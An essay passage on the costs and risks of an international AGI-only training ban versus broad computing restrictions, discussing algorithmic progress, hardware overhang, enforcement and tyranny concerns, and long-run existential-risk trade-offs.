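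Researchers under a cap would also have trouble telling which new ideas were good. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who said that many improvements look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Investors would probably move their money elsewhere if nobody could legally sell a better model. A ban could therefore conceivably cut the pace of progress to a tenth, at least if the major powers enforced it.

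A single discovery could still undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of progress at the lowest rate. Governments can recall chips, but Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, classes better methods as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that these limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. A secret team could already use today's models as assistants.

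### What a broader ban on hardware would add

Cheaper chips would make the problem worse, because more people could afford the same number of operations. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year and the price of compute falls by 30% each year, the cost of training that model falls by a factor of 4.3 each year. A run that costs $100 million today would cost about $69,000 in five years.

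*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more and more hardware over time or monitor a large amount from the start. A broad restriction on fabs would keep chips from improving, so inspectors would only have to account for better AI methods.

Better methods could quickly overcome even a much lower limit on hardware. If methods became three times as efficient each year, lowering the limit by a factor of 1,000 would add only 6.3 years before they caught up. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, it would add two and a half years. A research ban that slowed this progress to a tenth of its pace would let people keep their phones and make the whole period before methods caught up ten times as long.

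Very low limits might last longer than this. If small runs become only 1.35 times more efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, a limit 1,000 times lower would last another 23 years. It would also leave researchers with little hardware for experiments. Methods must stop improving at some point, because every program needs some computing power. A limit below that point would hold for ever, but nobody knows where it is.

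Scott Alexander, summarising a 2023 debate about pausing AI, described how an AGI-only agreement could gradually become a broad one. He imagined governments tightening the limits until people had only punch cards left or had to accept AI, though he thought this might gain a few decades. To prevent this, governments would mainly have to slow research enough for the limits to stay well above the power of home computers.

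Governments could also slow the drift by controlling AI chips more carefully. Peter Barnett suggests renting small customers time in large data centres instead of selling them chips, and keeping chip-making equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. If violators learned to train a model across many small sites, governments could first limit how much memory an unmonitored site may have. That would affect far fewer people than lowering the limit on chips.

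Enforcement would be much harder once somebody had trained a dangerous model, because a few chips would be enough to run it. The parameters of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors would therefore have to watch even small groups of chips, so an AGI-only agreement can stay narrow only if it prevents anyone from training such a model.

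### What happens if the halt collapses

A restriction may also end suddenly, because of a war or a new government. The danger then depends on what people built in the meantime. If they kept making chips, the first developer to break the ban could use all of them at once, a problem known as hardware overhang.

Chips could accumulate quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which makes AI chips called TPUs, doubled its shipments of computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. The third quarter's shipments would fill a hundred clusters, each with the computing power of 20,000 H100s.

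The next table shows what might follow a five-year halt. It assumes that the stock of AI chips doubles every year if production continues, and that a tenth of the chips fail each year if production stops. It also assumes that methods improve threefold each year if research continues. The last column multiplies the growth in chips by the improvement in methods.

| During the halt | Chips at the end | Improvement in methods | Largest possible run, compared with today's |
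|---|---|---|---|
| Production and research continue | 32 times as many | 243 times | 7,800 times as effective |
| Production continues, research stops | 32 times as many | None | 32 times as effective |
| Production stops, research continues | 59% of today's | 243 times | 140 times as effective |
| Both stop | 59% of today's | None | 0.6 times as effective |

Without a halt, the progress in the first row would have taken five years, and researchers could have studied each generation of models before the next one arrived. After a halt collapses, developers might make the same progress in a few months.

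MIRI's draft would lead to the outcome in the second row if its research ban worked, because fabs could go on supplying monitored data centres. A broad restriction that also banned research would have the advantage of leading to the outcome in the fourth row. But governments could get most of that advantage by limiting only the production of AI chips, which are a tiny share of all chips sold. Companies would then have fewer chips for running existing models, though hospitals and carmakers could still buy ordinary processors.

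The size of the jump is uncertain. AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in the history of other technologies and found no clear example, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*. A reader of the study on AI Impacts' website suggested that AI might differ because most technologies improve only when people do research on them, whereas AI may be held back mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The jump could still be limited, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train better models with them, and experienced engineers would have found other jobs.

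The danger seems greatest after a short pause with a known end date. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, expected companies to spend a six-month pause building data centres, preparing data and developing improvements to combine later. Using illustrative numbers, he thought a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress could be better than a 10% chance after a two-year pause and 18 months of rapid progress. He preferred a lasting international agreement to either option.

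Rob Bensinger, whose *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) started the exchange, answered that three years would not be enough to make AI safe, whether progress was smooth or sudden. He argued that even if a two-year pause gained only six months, governments could use that time to agree on a longer pause. Manheim doubted this because slower progress would give governments less new evidence of danger. His worry about short pauses seems justified, but it applies much less to an agreement that controls chips and has no end date.

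### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would make permanent global tyranny too likely. She recommends an essay by Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI), who argues that to last more than a few decades, a ban would probably need a global police state.

Matthew Barnett argues that training a human-level AI will keep getting cheaper. Based on estimates of the brain's computing power, he expects that 10^24 FLOP will eventually be enough, and that much compute cost only about $1 million in 2023. If he is right, MIRI's cap would one day allow a training run large enough to produce AGI. He also argues that a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade, and that governments cannot even stop small countries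 from becoming tax havens, where the reward for defiance is far smaller.

He fears they would end up with something like a scheme Bostrom once imagined, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck and officials watch for suspicious behaviour.

Another participant in the 2023 debate replied that societies often stop a technology without anything so dramatic. For 45 years after 1978, no American utility finished a nuclear reactor begun after that date. Regulators did this by making new plants too expensive, though someone in 1978 might have expected it to take a war or a dictatorship. The rest of the economy kept growing. The American rules also seem to have slowed reactor research in other countries, because innovation depends on skilled people, investors and suppliers who do not easily move abroad.

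The reply also distinguishes between preventing an invention and preventing its spread. A country can copy a working technology much more easily than it can develop one that nobody has shown to be possible or profitable. This favours a ban on AGI that starts before AGI exists. The participant conceded that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that there is much less for a pause of a thousand years. Over that long, every generation would have to persuade the next that the ban was worthwhile, and a police state whose own officials stopped believing in it would not last either.

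Nuclear power is a rather easy case, because utilities could burn coal and gas instead and a secret reactor would not endanger the whole world. Still, the reply is convincing as long as AGI requires a large data centre, because governments can then enforce the ban through a few companies, much as they regulate reactors. Matthew Barnett's fear becomes much more realistic if a home computer is enough to build AGI.

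The police-state objection therefore applies from the beginning to a broad computing restriction with a low limit, because enforcing it would require searches of homes. An AGI-only agreement would require such searches only if methods improved so much that the limits had to cover home computers. Its members could still decide then that the surveillance was worse than the risk, and let the agreement end.

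### How much delay would be enough?

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for one lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe and leaders could always end it early. They suggest lifting the ban once researchers have a track record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a single cautious project that the whole world could monitor.

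Some of the time gained would go to problems other than making AI safe, such as mass unemployment and the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. Officials would probably need years to address these problems even if researchers made AI safe quickly.

A longer delay would help less if safety research depends on having better AI to study. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose predicts that safety research would stall during a pause, and that plausible but false theories would become accepted because nobody could test them. This is a serious objection to banning powerful computers, which would take away the systems researchers now study. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's draft, because researchers could keep today's models, which they are far from understanding. But they still couldn't test their ideas on more capable systems.

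Some companies hope that AI will do much of the safety research, in which case a short pause could be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI good enough to solve the safety problem might already be dangerous, and people would have to trust its work before they knew how to make AI trustworthy. An early ban on AGI would also rule out building such an AI, so human researchers would need more time.

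The formula for the training cap can also be used to work out how much governments would have to slow research to get a particular delay. Suppose, as before, that AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, which is 10,000 times MIRI's cap. The cap would last ten years if methods improved by no more than 2.5 times a year, slightly less than the lowest of the four rates in the first table. It would last thirty years if they improved by no more than 1.36 times a year. With a cap 1,000 times lower, methods could improve by up to five times a year for the cap to last ten years, or up to 1.7 times a year for it to last thirty.

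A moderately effective research ban might be enough for a delay of about ten years, without taking away anyone's computer. A delay of thirty years would need a much stricter research ban. With a lower limit on hardware, the delay could survive more violations, but people would have to accept that limit for all thirty years, and the research ban would still have to work.

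## What each restriction would do to the long-run future

Some people alive today would die during a thirty-year delay, waiting for treatments that AGI might have provided. But thirty years is very short compared with how long humanity could survive, so people who care mainly about future generations have less reason to worry about how long a restriction lasts than about whether the world could recover from it.

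### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. Advanced technology might get 10^42 operations per second out of each star, and simulating a person takes about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17, or 10^38, simulated people at a time. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would lose 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Bostrom's lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulated people, is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

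Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the stars for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would mean losing 1% of that time. Raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would make up for that loss. Bostrom therefore considers a one-point cut in existential risk worth more than ten million years of delay. By the same reasoning, a thirty-year delay is only as bad as an extra 0.000003 percentage points of risk.

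Even a very destructive restriction might therefore matter little in the long run, provided that people recovered. Suppose a ban on computers ruined the economy and people needed 10,000 years to get back to today's technology. That would be horrible for everybody who lived through it, but by Bostrom's method it would be no worse than an extra 0.001 percentage points of existential risk. On this view, the serious objection to a broad restriction is that people might never recover. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use Bostrom's title now usually mean the loss from failing to settle space, rather than from settling it late.

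Bostrom's figure of ten million years holds only if the world would be almost perfectly safe during the delay. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence would end those dangers, every ten years of delay adds about one percentage point of existential risk. Lowering AI risk by one point would then justify only ten years of delay. For a delay of ten million years to be justified, the yearly risk from other causes would have to be well below one in a billion.

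Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, still thinks an ideally coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years. He expects that safety researchers could easily cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points a year at first, though perhaps they couldn't sustain that rate for decades. He rounded the 0.1 figure up from an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, and nobody has a reliable way to check it.

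### How the world might fail to recover

A broad restriction on computing could leave people less able to deal with other catastrophes. Astronomers use computers to track asteroids, and biologists use them to identify new viruses and design vaccines. If doing without computers raised the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, the risk over fifty years would rise by almost five percentage points.

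A broad restriction on computing might also reduce some of these dangers. Carlsmith thinks AI may be making biological catastrophes more likely by giving more people the skills to cause them. A broad restriction could take that help away, while MIRI's draft agreement would leave today's models in use. The net effect of a broad restriction probably depends on how low the limit is, since vaccine designers could do much more with the computers of 2015 than with those of 1985.

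Enforcing either restriction could start a war. MIRI's draft allows force as a last resort, and Carlsmith warns that attacks on a country's AI project could lead to war between great powers, which might itself endanger humanity's future. He also suggests that countries could build their approved data centres where rivals could easily destroy them, so that each side would have less to fear if the other broke its promise. A broad restriction would give more countries a reason to resist than a narrow one, and would make ordinary chip factories targets.

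Permanent stagnation, perhaps the most obvious worry about a ban on computers, seems less likely than it sounds. Engineers went from the first transistor in 1947 to mass-produced home computers in 1977 with nobody to copy. Engineers after a ban would have books, old machines and the knowledge that computers are possible, so they would probably rebuild them within a few generations unless somebody stopped them. Stagnation could be permanent only if a government or a taboo like the one in *Erewhon* kept the restriction in force everywhere, indefinitely.

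A restriction might also do damage that outlasts it, by changing what people value. One participant in the 2023 debate about pausing AI pointed out that East and West Germans still vote differently decades after reunification. He also objected that Bostrom's argument assumes the civilisation that eventually settles space will be equally good however long it waits. If human values are as fragile as many people worried about AI believe, a very long delay could make them worse. They could also improve, so this is more a reason to be uncertain about long delays than to oppose them.

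### Could chip controls lead to permanent tyranny?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, a blog post by dsj, argues that strict worldwide chip controls would probably create significantly more risk than they remove. Whoever ran them would have great power, because the controls would be severe and computing power is so important. They might use that power to make their own rule permanent, especially now that many democracies are weakening. The result could be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering. The post therefore objects to the common argument that slowing AI would avoid a very large risk of catastrophe and only slightly delay AI's benefits, since the outcome depends on how governments slow it down.

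Supporters of controls often compare AI chips to uranium. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, whose writer advised the US government on chip export controls, replies that large amounts of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to detect only dangerous uses without invading everybody else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The paper accepts milder measures, such as some export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

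The privacy argument, like the police-state objection, is much weaker against MIRI's draft than against a low limit on all computers, because the draft would not require inspectors to know what each customer was doing with an existing model. One commenter in the pause debate argued that governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. But the privacy argument applies more strongly to the draft's ban on research. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving AI methods would be much scarier than tracking chips.

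Carlsmith shares some of the worry about concentrated power but points out that a regulator does not need to own the technology it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. Rival countries would find this arrangement harder to copy because they have no neutral regulator to trust with their secrets. They might end up running one joint AI project, which would concentrate a great deal of power. Members of an agreement could reduce the danger by dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what those bodies do, and giving the rules an expiry date.

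Unrestrained AI development could also lead to permanent tyranny, and this seems to be the best reply to the post. Past dictators needed soldiers and officials who might desert them, and every dictator eventually died. A regime with an obedient superintelligence could replace the soldiers and might never have to hand over power. A ban on AGI would keep this tool from everyone, as long as the enforcers obey it too. The ban would be most dangerous if the enforcers secretly exempted themselves, so inspecting their data centres would be especially important.

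A ban on ordinary computers would make access to computing unequal from the start, because officials could hardly search the whole world for forbidden machines without powerful computers of their own. They would have databases and automatic surveillance while everyone else had the equivalent of a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982.

Carlsmith adds that democracies could bring about lasting tyranny by restraining themselves while authoritarian countries overtook them. This is mainly a danger of restrictions that only some countries obey.

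### Why the world might need strong controls anyway

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives a reason to want much stronger global controls despite these dangers. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

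The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing highly illegal acts. Countries also have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade, a threshold far below existential catastrophe.

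Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If governments banned nuclear physics, physics students would work out why. If they tried to confiscate the materials, they could seize batteries and glass panes, but broken glass would still lie everywhere. Even in his optimistic version, people abandon cities, police carry out frequent raids, and those caught with forbidden items are executed on the spot.

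A world in which a gaming PC could run AGI would have a similar problem, because people would already have the dangerous ingredient at home. But a real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and an AGI that needs a large data centre is more like the real bomb than the imaginary one. Bostrom's hypothesis therefore supports keeping AGI hard to build, and would support policing everyone's computers only if AGI became easy to build.

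Bostrom considers a general halt to technological research unrealistic, but he favours slowing particularly dangerous work while speeding up protective technologies. One of his examples of dangerous work is using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce. A ban on AGI research fits this advice much better than a ban on improving computers, which have many protective uses.

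He also worries that controls would come too late. International agreements can take decades and a surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might give only days of warning. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that even this would make oppression more likely. If a bad ideology took over a world government, political progress could end, because no rival country would be left to show that something else worked better.

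Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the danger. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. For AI, the hypothesis and the argument about draconian controls are compatible, because the world might need such controls to survive and still be ruined by them.

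### How much added risk would be too much?

Suppose that governments would accept either restriction. Let *a* be the chance of an existential catastrophe under an AGI-only agreement. Let *b* be the chance under a broad restriction, leaving out any catastrophe that the restriction itself causes. Finally, let *q* be the added chance that the broad restriction causes a permanent loss, compared with the AGI-only agreement. Humanity keeps its long-run future with a probability of 1 − *a* under the AGI-only agreement and (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) under the broad restriction. The broad restriction is therefore better only if

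*q* < (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

In the earlier example of 10% and 5%, *q* must be below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If tyranny, war, stagnation and weaker defences each added a separate 1.5% chance of permanent loss, *q* would be 5.9% and the AGI-only agreement would be better. Twenty extra years of delay, at Carlsmith's 0.1% a year, would by themselves add about two percentage points to *q*.

| Risk under the AGI-only agreement (*a*) | Risk under the broad restriction (*b*) | Broad restriction is better only if *q* is below |
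|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |

The case for a broad restriction is strongest when the AGI-only agreement would work badly. Someone who expects secret projects to defeat the AGI-only agreement half the time, but a broad restriction only rarely, could accept a large risk of tyranny (bottom row). If the alternative is no agreement, with the 30% risk assumed earlier, a broad restriction that leaves a 5% risk is better as long as *q* is below 26%.

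In these figures, every permanent loss counts as equal to extinction, but some would be better and some worse. Let *v* be the value of the world after the loss, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a good future is 1. The limit on *q* is then the figure in the table divided by 1 − *v*. If people lived on in a stagnant society half as good as the good future, *v* would be 0.5 and the 5.3% limit would rise to 10.5%. If they lived under a tyranny as far below extinction in value as the good future is above it, *v* would be −1 and the limit would fall to 2.6%.

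Nobody can estimate *q* to within a few percentage points, but it must depend heavily on how broad the restriction is and how long it lasts. For a ten-year limit on large data centres, *q* could plausibly stay under 5%, but that would be much less likely for a worldwide hunt for home computers with no end date.

### Could a ban on AGI become permanent?

An AGI-only agreement could also last too long. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Biologists also paused some experiments on combining DNA from different species in 1974, but they met the following year to agree on safety precautions, and the work resumed. The biologists had a procedure for deciding which experiments were safe, and an AGI agreement would need one too.

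Some supporters of a ban would accept a permanent one. Aguirre's earlier essay *Close the Gates* (2023) argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He expects people to lose control of such systems soon after they begin to compete with human intelligence. He hopes that AI tools without the dangerous combination of generality, autonomy and high ability could provide many of the same benefits. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more of those benefits than Aguirre hopes. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently, though a later Congress could repeal it.

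Other advocates propose conditions for ending a ban:

- Scher and colleagues want a record of solved safety problems and broad agreement among researchers on methods.
- A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute asks for broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and controllable, and for strong public support.
- Grace includes halting a type of AI until people can be strongly confident in its safety, which might mean for ever if that type is inherently unsafe.
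- Yudkowsky and Soares want people to enhance human intelligence first, so that smarter researchers can work out how to make AI safe.
- *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the 2023 debate, describes a pause that lasts until society has made its political preparations. Manheim's version would have an agency like the US drug regulator approve small AIs quickly and examine the most advanced ones closely.

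Of these, only Manheim's agency gives a particular body a routine way to give approval. The conditions that require consensus are easy to support but might never be met, because some researchers will always disagree. Carlsmith criticises advocates who demand something close to proof, since the world faces other dangers while it waits. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of AI, with safety standards that a developer could meet. He thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban would be effective enough to prevent it forever.

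Even governments that wanted to lift the ban might not agree on how. An international body would need to know how a new American system worked to judge whether it was safe. The US government would probably assume that any Chinese staff would send the details home, where a secret project could use them. Carlsmith considers this a major obstacle to any agreement that lets rivals approve each other's AI. The easiest way to avoid the problem would be to approve no new systems, which would keep the ban in place.

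Even a temporary ban could do great harm if another existential catastrophe happens before it is lifted. If each year there is a chance *h* of such a catastrophe and a chance *u* that governments lift the ban safely, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is about *h* / (*h* + *u*). If *h* is 0.1% and *u* is 2%, the ban lasts about fifty years on average and that chance is 4.8%. If disagreements reduce *u* to 0.2%, it rises to one in three. This assumes that safe AGI would end the other dangers, which is optimistic, because Carlsmith expects that the first years after safe superintelligence could still be dangerous.

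A broad restriction would make a safe exit harder. It would take away the AI systems that safety researchers study and the computers needed to simulate human brains in detail. Such simulations are one way to get researchers who think much faster. Carlsmith reports an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on them, so a large effort might speed up progress considerably, but not with 1985-level computers. The main option left would be to enhance people biologically, which he expects to take more than a decade.

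### If the far future counts for less

Bostrom notes that his conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, but a modest rate can change which restriction is better. In the earlier example, an AGI-only agreement lasts ten years and carries a 10% risk of permanent loss, while a broad restriction lasts thirty years and carries a 5% risk. Suppose that nearly all the value lies after safe AGI arrives. If people discount the future by more than about 0.27% a year, the extra twenty years of delay outweigh the extra safety. At 1% a year, the AGI-only agreement is better even if the broad restriction carries no risk of permanent loss.

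Other people think ethics requires us to make people happy but gives us no duty to create more happy people. Bostrom explains that, on this view, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut existing lives short, by perhaps 40 years each. Preventing it would be very important, but would not automatically outweigh problems such as poverty and disease. If advanced technology could give people now alive a chance of very long lives, they would also have a reason to develop it quickly.

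How much they should hurry depends on how fast people die while they wait. Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model is too high, because only about 0.75% of people die each year. At this lower rate, the eight-month wait described earlier becomes about 11 years under Bostrom's simplest formula. The right wait is probably somewhere in between, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

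On the view that people who never exist miss nothing, permanent stagnation is not a great loss. But many who hold this view still think it wrong to create miserable lives, so they would judge a permanent tyranny at least as bad as Bostrom does. They therefore have strong reason to fear the enforcement of a broad restriction, which could lead to such a tyranny, because they see little benefit in protecting a vast future population that would offset the risk.

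A future without AGI might also be very good. Someone on an online forum asked why humanity could not accept the human condition, with lives of about a hundred years and no AGI, for 10,000 years or more. A person who thinks such a future is 90% as good as any other has much less reason to fear a permanent ban, and in the example above could accept a *q* of up to 53%. But this applies only if the broad restriction leaves people with lives that good. A permanent ban on AGI alone would let people keep hospitals, weather forecasts and video games, so they would still prefer it to the broad restriction if it worked.

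They would also have to make such a future last. At a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would survive for about 1,000 years on average. With ten billion people living for a century each, that is roughly 100 billion more lives, which is about as many as there have been so far but almost nothing compared with the number Bostrom's galaxies could hold. To last much longer, people would have to make nuclear war and pandemics far less likely without help from AGI, which would probably be easier with computers.
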